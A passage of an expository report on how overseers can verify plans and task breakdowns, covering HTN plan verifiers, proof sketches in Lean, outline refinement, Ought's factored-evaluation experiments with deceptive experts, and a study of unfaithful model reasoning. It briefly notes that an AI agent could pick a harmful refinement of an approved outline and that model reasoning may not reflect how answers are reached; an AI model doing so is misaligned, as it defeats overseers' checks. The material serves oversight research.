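They also found cases that are easier to verify. If the network is a single chain, the verifier compares two lists. If no task has any ordering constraint, it counts the actions of each kind and simulates the plan. Between these extremes, verification takes polynomial time if a fixed limit applies to how many tasks can be mutually unordered, not counting tasks with no ordering constraints. Extending this to networks with compound tasks requires further conditions.

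Deciding whether any solution exists is a different problem, and a harder one:

| Question | Classical planning | Totally ordered HTN | HTN in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this plan a solution? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does any solution exist? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME is the class it can solve in exponential time. The complete problems are the hardest in each class. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Finding a plan can be undecidable because a method can be recursive, which leaves no limit on how long a search may have to continue. A planner's failure to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that the task is impossible. Verification avoids the unlimited search because the plan's length limits how much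 useful splitting could have occurred, so checking a plan is easier for an overseer than finding it was for the planner.

All these results measure the size of a model that lists every action separately for every combination of objects. Such models can be very large. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations give 45 million load actions.

The planner usually knows which methods it used, so Höller and colleagues proposed requiring planners in the International Planning Competition to output their decompositions. Behnke and colleagues showed that verifying a plan stays NP-complete even if the verifier knows which methods the planner applied but not which action in the plan corresponds to which task in the resulting network. If the planner also labels every action with its place in the hierarchy, the verifier only has to confirm each step. An overseer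 can ask an AI agent for the same labels.

### Three kinds of verifier

When a plan comes without its hierarchy, a verifier can search for one by parsing the plan, or by translating the verification problem into logic or into a new planning problem.

Parsing works because an HTN resembles a grammar. Actions correspond to words, compound tasks to kinds of phrase, and methods to the rules for building phrases. A plan follows from the methods if it is a sentence the grammar allows. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions* (Lin, Behnke and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to totally ordered models by extending CYK, a standard parsing algorithm.

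They first rewrite the model so that no method has more than two subtasks. For every stretch of the plan, from action $i$ to action $j$, the algorithm then computes the set $A[i,j]$ of tasks that could have produced it. For stretches of at least two actions, the main rule is

$$c \in A[i,j] \quad\text{if}\quad c \to \langle c_1, c_2\rangle,\; c_1 \in A[i,k],\; c_2 \in A[k+1,j]$$

for some method that splits $c$ into $c_1$ and $c_2$ and some dividing point $k$ with $i \le k < j$. Further rules deal with single actions and with methods that have one subtask or none. Because the algorithm stores the results for short stretches, it can reuse them for longer ones.

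In the full delivery plan, "take the box to the airport" is in $A[1,4]$ and "send the box by air" is in $A[5,8]$, so "deliver the box" is in $A[1,8]$. That entry covers the whole plan, so the plan passes. In the unscanned plan, no compound task can produce "load the plane, fly, unload the plane" without a scan, so "deliver the box" is not in $A[1,7]$ and the algorithm rejects the plan. The running time is $O(|M| \times n^3)$ for $|M|$ methods and $n$ actions, so doubling the length of the plan multiplies the work by about eight.

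Partially ordered models need a different method, because the actions of one compound task may be scattered through the plan. Some parsers can handle this. Another approach is to write a logical formula that can be satisfied exactly when a suitable hierarchy exists, and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning* (Lin, Behnke and Bercher, 2023) uses variables for statements such as "this method applies at this point in the tree" and "the fifth action of the plan is this leaf". The formula requires each method to bring in all its subtasks, each action to match exactly one leaf, and the matching to respect the order.

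Their verifier starts with hierarchies one level deep and adds a level whenever the solver finds no solution. It stops when no deeper hierarchy could produce a plan this short. A simple formula for this limit is $2 \times |\pi| \times (|C| + 1)$, where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in the plan and $|C|$ is the number of compound tasks. For the full delivery plan, this gives $2 \times 8 \times 5 = 80$ levels, though the real hierarchy has three. A loose limit doesn't slow the search when the plan is valid, because the search ends at level three. But the verifier must search up to the limit to reject an invalid plan, so a tighter limit can be worth computing.

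The remaining approach is to check the plan with a planner. In *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems*, Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues (2022) turn the verification problem into a new HTN planning problem that has a solution only if the original plan was valid. Any HTN planner can then try to solve it. On plans from the 2020 competition, this approach outperformed the parsing and SAT verifiers of the time.

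The two 2023 papers compare newer verifiers with this one. Each verifier had ten minutes and 8 GB of memory per plan.

| Models | Verifier | Valid plans confirmed | Invalid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totally ordered | Older parser | 9,158 of 10,961 | 1,301 of 1,406 |
| | Planning | 10,925 | 1,364 |
| | CYK | 10,917 | 1,406 |
| Partially ordered | Planning, with a SAT-based planner | 1,201 of 1,211 | 64 of 339 |
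| | Planning, with a search-based planner | 1,115 | 300 |
| | New SAT verifier, loose limit | 1,206 | 317 |
| | New SAT verifier, tight limit | 1,206 | 339 |

The CYK verifier was also much faster than the planning approach in many of the totally ordered domains, and the new SAT verifier was consistently faster on the partially ordered ones. An older SAT verifier doesn't support preconditions on methods, so Lin and colleagues tested it on versions of the totally ordered models without those preconditions. It confirmed 1,036 of 11,304 valid plans, compared with 9,946 for CYK.

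The planning approach is good at confirming valid plans and less reliable at rejecting invalid ones. All 64 plans that it rejected with the SAT-based planner contained actions that did not exist in the model, so a simple preliminary check was enough to reject them. An overseer who relies on such a verifier will see many timeouts on bad plans, and should treat a timeout as "not verified" rather than assume the plan was merely complicated.

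Lin and colleagues made most of the invalid plans in the partially ordered test by altering valid ones. They made one change to each of 300 valid plans, adding, deleting or swapping actions, and then discarded the plans that were still valid. This left 201, so about a third of the altered plans were apparently still valid. Checking each plan for a match with its original would have rejected those as well.

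### When a method's precondition must hold

The empty method in the delivery model should apply only if the truck is already at the shop. An author can express this as a method precondition, a fact that must hold before the method can be used. When Lin and colleagues removed method preconditions from the totally ordered models, 343 of the 1,406 invalid plans became valid.

A method isn't an action, though, so it is less obvious when its precondition has to hold. In SHOP, a family of HTN planners, it must hold immediately before the method's first action. HDDL, the language the International Planning Competition uses for hierarchical problems, adds an invisible checking action that must come somewhere before the method's other actions. The two rules are equivalent in a totally ordered model, but in a partially ordered one, HDDL's rule allows an unrelated action between the check and the method's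 first action.

*But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that must ship an order and maintain its loading bay. Maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it, while the shipping method requires the bay to be open. The HDDL rule allows the robot to check that the bay is open, close it, load and dispatch the order, and then reopen it, so a valid plan can send the order out through a closed bay. In a version with five actions, the HDDL rule accepts all 30 possible orderings, and the SHOP rule accepts 19.

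The designers of HDDL chose the weaker rule because they saw no easy way to translate the stronger one into a standard HTN without method preconditions. Oates found a translation that needs only two extra facts, "free" and "lock". The check for a method requires "free" and replaces it with "lock". While the lock is on, the only steps allowed are the checks of nested methods that share the same first action and that first action itself, which turns the lock off, so nothing can close the bay in the meantime. Since any of several subtasks could come first, the translation makes a variant of the method for each.

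The translated model is at most quadratically larger than the original. Oates proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, that the translated model accepts exactly the plans that satisfy the SHOP rule. Planners that only support standard HTNs can now apply the stronger rule.

Existing parsers still use the SHOP rule, while the SAT and planning approaches follow HDDL, so two correct verifiers can disagree about the same partially ordered plan. The overseer has to find out which rule a verifier applies. It also helps to attach important conditions to the actions themselves. If loading required an open bay, both rules would reject the robot's plan. Similarly, making a stopped website a precondition of copying the records is safer than checking only at the start of the move that nobody is changing them.

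### What a pass proves

If the verifier works correctly, a pass proves that the plan is executable in the model and, for an HTN, that it follows from the model's methods. Whether the plan would work in the real world depends on how accurate the model is.

Even very small models can be wrong. In an example from Aiello and Georgievski, the formal definition of leaving the house requires only that the person is inside. A plan to get the keys and leave therefore passes the check, even though the door is locked and the plan never unlocks it.

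According to Georgievski and Aiello, the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP in 2000 because of the same kind of mistake in its hand-written domain knowledge. SHOP produced plans that did not solve the competition's problems, even though they presumably followed from its model.

In the database move, the verifier's decisions depend on which methods the author has written. Suppose the only method is to back up the database, stop the website, copy the records, count them and switch over. The verifier will correctly reject the no-backup plan, but it will also reject the live-copy plan, because nobody has written a method for copying while the website runs. Both good plans will pass if the author adds that method, but the no-backup plan will also pass if the author forgets to include the backup step.

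So the overseer should check why a plan was rejected. If an action's precondition isn't met, the verifier has found a specific problem to investigate. If no method accounts for the plan, the plan may be faulty, or it may be a good idea that the model's author didn't think of. The overseer should then look at the plan, and perhaps extend the model, before sending it back. Verification also assumes that each method achieves its compound task. *More than a Name* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) examines that separate question.

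Running the verifier on plans whose quality is already known can reveal mistakes in a model. Lin and colleagues point out that if a plan that should be a solution fails, the model has a flaw. A bad plan that passes also reveals a flaw. For example, testing the no-backup plan on a model that left out backups would have exposed the omission, because the plan would have passed.

### Can language models write the models?

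Writing an HTN takes expertise and time, which is a serious obstacle if an agent faces a new kind of task every day. A language model could write the HTN from a plain English description. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,270 planning problems. For each problem, Gemini wrote a classical model in PDDL, the standard language for classical planning, and an HTN in HDDL.

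| | Classical model | HTN |
|---|---|---|
| Output followed the requested format | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
| Planner could load the model | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| Planner found a plan | 401 (18%) | 17 (0.7%) |

The comparison puts HTNs at a disadvantage because the descriptions specified the actions but no hierarchy, so the language model had to invent one. The model also could not correct its output after an error message. Gemini 2.0 Flash is far behind current models, so the syntax figures are probably out of date. For example, Oates used Claude to help write the Lean proof, and Lean is at least as strict as HDDL.

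Faithfulness to the task is harder to measure, and better syntax doesn't guarantee it. In one example from Puerta-Merino and colleagues, the method for moving a block to the table leaves out the step of taking it off the stack. The planner still loads the model and finds a plan, so no error appears. A verifier using the model could accept plans that skip the step and reject plans that include it.

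Comparing the planner's output with a known correct plan doesn't show whether the model is correct either. As Puerta-Merino and colleagues explain, a good model may lead to a different plan, and a bad model may lead to the same plan by coincidence. Even a correct reference model wouldn't be enough, because two different models can both describe the task properly. The overseer therefore has to judge the model, instead of the plan, without an answer key. This can still be worthwhile if one model is used for hundreds of plans, since that justifies the time a person needs to read it carefully. For a task that comes up once, it may be quicker to read the plan.

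If the same language model writes both the plan and the HTN, a step it leaves out of the plan may well be missing from the HTN's methods too. A plan with no backup would then pass, because the methods don't require one.

*LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this field, notes that current systems generate only one formal model for each domain, which may miss constraints that people expect. An easy precaution would be to have several formal models written independently, preferably by different language models, and to check each plan against all of them. If the results differ, a person can look for the assumption that caused the difference and decide whether it is right. Comparing them wouldn't reveal a requirement that every formal model leaves out.

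## Checking that the subtasks add up to the task

Plan verification assumes that the methods in the formal model are good ones, so that finishing a method's subtasks finishes the task. Checking this assumption means asking whether the task would be done if every subtask succeeded exactly as written, and whether every subtask can succeed. A breakdown can do well on one question and badly on the other, and the repairs differ. If the subtasks don't add up to the task, the plan needs another subtask or a stronger one, but if a subtask is impossible, the plan needs a different route.

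### Conditions from requirements engineering

Requirements engineers, who work out what a piece of software has to do, break goals into subgoals in much the same way. One of their methods, KAOS, has exact conditions for a good breakdown. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) apply these conditions to reusable patterns in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*. Suppose $G$ is the goal, $G_1, \ldots, G_n$ are the subgoals and $D$ is a list of background facts.

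- **Entailment:** the goal follows from the subgoals and the background facts, or $D, G_1, \ldots, G_n \models G$.
- **Consistency:** the subgoals and the background facts don't contradict each other, or $D, G_1, \ldots, G_n \not\models \text{false}$.
- **Minimality:** without any one of the subgoals, the goal no longer follows.

Entailment is a strict version of completeness, and minimality is a strict version of non-redundancy. Consistency is also required because contradictory statements entail every claim. Suppose a breakdown of the database move includes the subgoals "customers can place orders throughout" and "no record changes during the copying". Every order changes a record, so they can't both hold, but together they would still logically entail that the move succeeds.

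The result of this check depends heavily on the background facts $D$. If $D$ includes "copying never damages a record", the no-backup plan entails a safe move, and the backup in the overnight plan violates minimality. Without that assumption, the backup is necessary. An overseer should therefore write down the facts that a breakdown relies on and check them as carefully as the subtasks.

An engineer can fill in the details of a general pattern that Darimont and van Lamsweerde already proved correct, instead of proving entailment afresh each time. In one pattern, the engineer picks a milestone, then sets one subgoal to reach it and another to get from there to the goal. The box delivery fits this pattern, with the airport as the milestone.

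### Breaking down a proof

For every whole number $n$, $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6. Here are four ways to break down the proof:

| Subgoals: $n^3 - n$ is divisible by... | Do they entail the goal? | Are they true? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 4, and 3 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yes | Yes |

The breakdown into divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 is good. Any number divisible by both is divisible by 6, and each part is easy to prove because $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$, the product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of these numbers is even, and exactly one is a multiple of 3.

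Without the part about 3, the breakdown is incomplete, since a number like 4 is divisible by 2 but not by 6. If we replace 2 with 4, the goal still follows, because a number divisible by 4 and 3 is divisible by 12, and so by 6. But someone could spend a long time trying to prove the part about 4, which is false, since $n^3 - n$ is 6 when $n = 2$, and 6 isn't divisible by 4.

The last breakdown passes both tests, but it is useless because its only subgoal is the original problem.

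### Proof sketches with gaps

Proof assistants such as Lean can check entailment before anyone has proved the subgoals. Here is the good breakdown in Lean:

```lean
theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have by_two   : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := sorry
  have by_three : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := sorry
  omega
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", and `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. The last line calls a built-in procedure for integer arithmetic to combine the two parts. Lean accepts this sketch but warns that it is incomplete. If the author deletes the line about 3, Lean reports an error. If the author instead changes the 2 to a 4, Lean still accepts the sketch with the same warning.

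The built-in procedure treats $n^3$ as an unknown number, so it can't prove the theorem without the subgoals. If the check allowed all of arithmetic as background facts, the theorem would follow from any list of subgoals, even an empty one, and the entailment check would be useless.

Several recent AI provers work from sketches like this. In *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025), a general language model writes a sketch and turns each gap into a separate theorem. Lean then checks that the original theorem follows from these. In *MechMath* (2026), a language model instead attempts a whole proof, and a program replaces the parts that Lean rejects with placeholders, each of which becomes a new subgoal.

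At this point, Hilbert has shown that the subgoals together imply the theorem, but not that they are true. A specialised prover tries to prove each subgoal up to four times. If every attempt fails, the general model judges whether the subgoal is true and correctly stated, and if it finds a problem, the system revises the sketch. Hilbert tries the prover first because it takes less compute and a proof makes the judgement unnecessary.

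Some of the bad subgoals lack a necessary condition. Others fail because of Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines $2 - 3$ as 0, so a claim that is true of ordinary subtraction may be false in Lean. Breaking problems down is still very effective. On 244 high-school competition problems, the prover alone solved 75%, while Hilbert with two levels of breakdown solved 98.4%.

### How often the subgoals are false

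Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure in *Goedel-Code-Prover*. Their system, which proves that programs meet their specifications, rejects a breakdown if Lean can't derive the goal from the proposed subgoals (lemmas) or if testing on random inputs finds a counterexample to any lemma. Across three sets of problems, Lean couldn't derive the goal in 45 to 59% of attempted breakdowns. Random testing refuted at least one lemma in 32 to 46% of runs, each of which could include many attempts.

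Random testing takes little compute and is good at catching mistakes that affect many cases. The claim that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 4 is false for a quarter of all integers, so a test of ten random values would miss the mistake only about 6% of the time. A lemma that fails only in rare cases could easily pass, though the system would then be unable to prove it.

Li, Yang and colleagues also tested the original goals this way and found counterexamples to 47 of 427. In those cases the program didn't meet its specification. Revising the breakdown can't fix a false goal, because any breakdown that entails it must contain a false subgoal or rely on a false background fact.

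*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between the two failures to choose repairs. Its system writes a blueprint, a graph of lemmas leading to the theorem, and tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel. When it fails to prove a lemma, it changes or drops the lemma if it appears to be false ("statement wrong"), or splits it into smaller ones if it appears to be true but too hard to prove directly ("proof too hard").

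The system's initial blueprints led to proofs of 200 of 672 university competition problems, and after up to 16 rounds of revision the total was 508. Some of that gain probably came from more attempts, so it doesn't measure the value of the diagnoses alone.

A separate check for false subgoals doesn't always help. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a prover for TLA+, a language for specifying computer systems. The prover tried to prove the negation of each subgoal, but this caught no bad subgoals that its other checks had missed. The prover's language model may rarely have proposed false subgoals, or the breakdowns that contained them may not have entailed the goal anyway.

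Still, the failure rates for program proofs show that plausible breakdowns often fail, even in a field where every statement is exact. A failed breakdown wastes only a prover's computing time, because Lean will not certify a proof with a gap. An ordinary plan has no such safeguard, so its overseer may discover that a subtask is impossible only after several others are done.

### Whether the subtasks are any easier

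A breakdown can be true, consistent and minimal even if its only subgoal restates the problem, so a prover needs a further test. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a reviewer. After Lean accepts a sketch, the model judges whether the subgoals are relevant, easier than the original problem and likely to lead to a full proof. Without this review, the system may keep expanding breakdowns that make no progress.

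*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) has a rubric for the same purpose. A sketch fails if a lemma is false, if a lemma restates the whole theorem, or if the difficult step of combining the lemmas is hidden in another lemma. A business plan can have this last flaw too, for example if it lists three easy subtasks followed by "integrate the results".

Li, Yang and colleagues use a formula. They measure the difficulty $d$ of a statement by counting its logical and computational operators, such as "and", "for all" and "length of". The score for breaking a goal $G$ into lemmas $L_1, \ldots, L_k$ is

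$$S = v \cdot \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\, 0\right), \qquad \bar d = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}.$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the breakdown passes the entailment check and random testing, and 0 otherwise. When $T$ is small, $\bar d$ is close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma, so adding an easy lemma doesn't hide a hard one. In one of the paper's examples, the goal has 18 operators and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. With $T = 1$, $\bar d$ is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. A breakdown that just restates the goal scores 0.

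Counting operators is a crude measure, since a short statement like Fermat's Last Theorem can be very hard to prove, but it worked well on these problems. The unnormalised version of the score ranked a problem that the system went on to prove ahead of one that it didn't about 90% of the time. Better breakdowns also greatly improved the results. On one set of problems, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% unaided and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro broke them down first.

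Most plans have no equivalent of an operator count. The overseer can still compare the work a subtask requires with the work the original request required, and be suspicious if they are the same.

### Giving planning tasks stated effects

A compound task in an ordinary HTN has a name and methods but no stated effects, so the model contains no test of whether a method achieves the task. Suppose someone adds a method for "send the box by air" whose only subtask is "scan the box". A plan to drive the box to the airport and scan it is now a valid solution, even though the box never leaves the airport.

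*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) solves this by giving each compound task preconditions and effects. For example, the effect of sending the box by air is that the box is in the other city. The planner inserts a verifier task after the subtasks of every method. The verifier task is an action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the compound task's effects. If the box is still at the airport, the verifier task can't be applied, so the planner rejects the breakdown.

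This makes it possible to use breakdowns from an unreliable source. When ChatHTN has no method that works, it prompts ChatGPT for a sequence of actions and checks the result with a verifier task. It also checks the handwritten methods. These had always worked together, but they sometimes failed to achieve their tasks once ChatGPT's breakdowns were in the same plan. An overseer who replaces one part of a trusted plan should therefore check the other parts again.

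Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested the planner on deliveries, household chores and search and rescue, using GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. When they removed some of the methods, the planner found a valid plan in every test within the five attempts allowed, though one test took all five. When they made a problem unsolvable, the model still proposed sequences of actions, and the verifier tasks rejected them. They used only one problem in each domain, which is enough to show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would succeed on larger tasks.

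As with any formal model, the guarantee covers only what someone has written down. For the database move, the stated effects should include that every record is intact, and the simulation would need to represent the ways copying can fail.

### Judging an outline before the details exist

A verifier task is useful only once the planner has worked out the individual actions. Overseers often see an outline first, and accepting or rejecting it then would save time.

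One way to make an outline is to ignore some preconditions and restore them later. Someone who is locked in at home might first plan to unlock the door and leave, ignoring the need for keys, and then add a step to get the keys. This works if the keys are in the kitchen. If they are in the car outside, no added steps can make the outline work, even though the person could still get out by climbing through the window.

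Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, name the condition that rules out such dead ends. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the problem has a detailed solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a detailed one without going back to change the outline. They also give sufficient conditions for it, which a computer can check in polynomial time.

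The property can save an enormous amount of work. In a later analysis, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang suppose that there are $b$ choices for each action, that filling a gap in an outline takes $k$ actions, and that there are $n$ levels of detail. Refining an outline at level $i$, where level $n$ is the most abstract, costs about

$$k^{\,n-i}\, b^k,$$

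because the outline has $k^{\,n-i}$ gaps and each takes about $b^k$ steps of search. With ten choices, two actions per gap and three levels, the final plan has eight actions. Finding it takes about $100 + 200 + 400 = 700$ steps, compared with $10^8$ for a direct search.

But this calculation assumes that every outline can work and that the planner can fill each gap without affecting the others. Bacchus and Yang say that hierarchies often lack the property in practice, so they extend the model with a probability $p$ that an outline has a workable refinement. In experiments with two planners, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most outlines were workable, and sometimes made it less efficient when they weren't. An overseer should usually treat approval of an outline as provisional and be ready to reconsider it when the details arrive.

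Marthi, Russell and Wolfe developed a way to judge a particular outline without assuming that all outlines work. For each high-level action, they consider its reachable set, which contains every state that some choice of details could lead to. The exact set is often too complicated to compute, so they use two approximations. The pessimistic set contains only states that the planner can definitely reach, and the optimistic set contains every reachable state and possibly some others. Combining the sets for each action gives the sets for a whole plan $p$:

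$$R^-(p) \subseteq R(p) \subseteq R^+(p).$$

If the pessimistic set $R^-(p)$ contains a goal state, some way of filling in the details will work, and the planner can commit to the outline. If the optimistic set $R^+(p)$ contains no goal state, no way of filling in the details will work. Otherwise, the planner has to look at more detail.

Suppose the outline is to take the box to the airport on Monday and send it by air. The planner has found a Thursday flight with room but hasn't yet checked for one on Wednesday. No flights leave before Wednesday. The planner can accept the outline at once if the box has to arrive by Thursday, and reject it if the deadline is Tuesday. It needs to look up the Wednesday flight only if the deadline is Wednesday.

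*Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley thesis, adds bounds on cost that let a planner prove one outline is better than another before working out either in full. These conclusions, too, are only as reliable as the action descriptions.

This approach is called angelic semantics because it assumes that whoever fills in the details will choose them to reach the goal. That is reasonable when a planner is choosing for itself, but an overseer may be approving an outline for an AI agent that will choose the details later. The no-backup plan and the overnight plan could both be ways of carrying out "move the database safely overnight", and the agent could choose the bad one even though a good one exists. For an outline to be safe to approve whatever details the agent chooses, every state in the optimistic set must be acceptable, and the agent must not be able to get stuck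 or cause harm on the way.

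## Splitting the judgement into small questions

Many plans have no formal model, so someone has to read them. If a plan is too long for one overseer to read carefully, or requires expertise the overseer lacks, it may help to split the judgement into questions small enough to answer well and then combine the answers.

### Factored cognition

Ought's introductory page *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking down complicated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In the version Ought presented in 2018, a worker has about 15 minutes to work on a question. The worker can answer it directly or ask sub-questions, each of which a different person answers under the same rules, producing a tree of questions. Workers see only their own question and the answers to the sub-questions they asked. A question about a long text, such as a book, can include a pointer, which is a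 link that opens the relevant part.

These restrictions make the work easier to supervise. No worker builds up private knowledge over several weeks, so everything that led to the final answer is written down in the tree, where an overseer can inspect it.

Ought (2018) built a web app called Mosaic to test whether enough short contributions could match what one person achieves by thinking for a long time. It used people because the language models of the time were too weak. A problem from the middle of a maths textbook is a hard case, because someone who has reached that page has already solved dozens of easier problems and has a feel for what works. A series of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to put all of that into words. In principle, a tree of small questions can carry out any computation, but workers who each see so little of the problem may not be able to work out which computation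 is needed.

### Doing the work and judging it

In factored generation, the workers do the task themselves, so for the database move many people would each write a small part of the plan. Factored evaluation lets someone else do the task however they like and has the workers judge the result. They would answer small questions about a plan that an engineer or an AI agent had already written.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives three reasons why the organisation switched from generating answers to evaluating them. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. If an expert can already write good plans, there is no reason to rebuild that ability out of 15-minute pieces. When training a model, an evaluation measures how good an attempt is, while a worked example shows only one good way to do the task.

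Someone still has to choose the questions. In the 2018 design, a worker can first ask "what approach should we take to this question?" and then ask someone else to carry out the approach. Ought later wrote, "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." An overseer has to supervise the choice of questions as well, because badly chosen questions can lead to a wrong verdict even if every answer is right.

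Ought also tried to automate the choice with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For example, a good way to break down the question of how many cells a very small frog has is to find the volumes of the frog and of a cell, then divide. After training on human examples, GPT-2 produced breakdowns that matched the human ones 15% of the time. Current models would do far better on questions like these, which have a fairly standard breakdown.

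### One plan, four questions

The overnight plan from the start of the report is to back up the database, stop the website from changing records, copy the records, count them and wipe the old server. In the factored evaluation below, the main claim is that no customer's data will be lost. Four judges each answer one question and see only the evidence listed beside it.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
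|---|---|---|
| Will the records stay the same during the copying? | The website can't change records after midnight, and no other program can either | Very likely |
| If the copying damages a record, will someone notice? | Customers see their details on a monthly invoice | Very likely |
| Can the company restore a damaged record? | A full backup is on a third machine, which deletes files after 14 days | Very likely |
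| If the answers to the other questions are all yes, is the data safe? | The three questions and their answers, without the evidence | Very likely |

A simple way to combine the answers is to accept the plan if every judge answers yes. This plan passes, but it has a flaw. If the copying garbles Zoë's name, she notices it on her invoice three weeks later, after the third machine has deleted the backup.

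Each judge gave a sensible answer. A person who read all the evidence would have had a fair chance of comparing the 14 days with the monthly invoice, but the two facts went to different judges, and the fourth judge saw neither. Passing evidence up with the answers would help, but if all of it is passed up, the last judge has to read everything after all. It would be better to change the second question to "will someone notice within 14 days?" But whoever writes that question must already have realised that the timing matters, which is most of what it takes to find the flaw.

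### What happened when people tried it

Late in 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler by relay. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then handed over to someone who had seen none of it. They attempted 40 problems and solved four, working for a total of 48 hours, or an average of 72 minutes per problem attempted. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

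The longest chain had 41 players. One wrong line of code was still there at the end, probably because ten-minute turns were too short to understand the program and find the bug. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read, but made good progress when earlier players had left notes asking for something self-contained, such as a fast way to test whether a number is prime.

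Goldhaber and Evans are cautious about the result. Most players took only a few turns, so they had little chance to improve at handing over work, and there was no comparison group of people solving the same problems alone. The relay also tested generation, which is probably harder than evaluation.

In Ought's 2019 evaluation experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read only 650 characters, too few to cover the review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. For each question, a new judge with the same limits had to decide which expert's answer was honest. The experts could mislead in almost any way, but they could not misquote the review.

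Ought failed to show that this works reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over two months, and the judge at the top still had no answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways to divide the questions, but most of the methods they found were useful only under this game's rules. Ought's own staff also struggled.

In a simpler experiment that followed, an expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and quotations, whether or not it was true, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the case and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

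Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgements this way. When judges saw the claim without evidence, they did no better than chance. With the full cases, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This makes it useful to an overseer who cares most about keeping bad plans out, although it rejects more than half of the good ones.

The result is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how the judges' estimates are combined. Several judges assessed each step, and they disagreed a lot. For the figures above, Ought took roughly the lowest estimate for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%, a rule it picked after seeing the data. Under a more ordinary rule, which used the 25th-percentile estimate and a 50% threshold, only about 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with half of all claims in the set.

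Nine false claims passed under the ordinary rule. In eight of them, the judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. None established that the reviewer was glad about the politics, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

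Unlike the physicians who checked clinical notes, these judges were bad at noticing omissions, perhaps because they saw so little of each case or lacked training. Splitting up the judgement did not fix this weakness, which is the one that matters most for plans.

Some claims also passed because a quotation meant something different in context. For example, the quotations for a claim about "high-school activists" called the characters "kids" and "brats". The characters were immature adults, and one had finished college, but the evidence for that was spread across the review.

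### Answering each question in a separate context

Language models can answer the sub-questions instead of people. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. They wanted to know whether sub-questions make a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how the model actually reached its answer.

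One of their example questions is whether Scooby-Doo, the cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In factored decomposition, it first writes sub-questions, such as "how big is an average kangaroo pouch?" Fresh copies of the model answer these without seeing the original question, and the model then uses their answers to answer the original question. In a third method, the model also writes and answers sub-questions, but all in one context.

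| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changes after someone inserts a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a misleading cue | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

If a model's answer stays the same when someone corrupts its reasoning, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. By this measure, writing sub-questions made the model rely more on its reasoning, even when it answered them all in a single context. Sub-questions protected against misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, only when they were answered in separate contexts. A copy of the model that sees only one sub-question can't favour the answer the user hinted at, because it doesn't see the hint.

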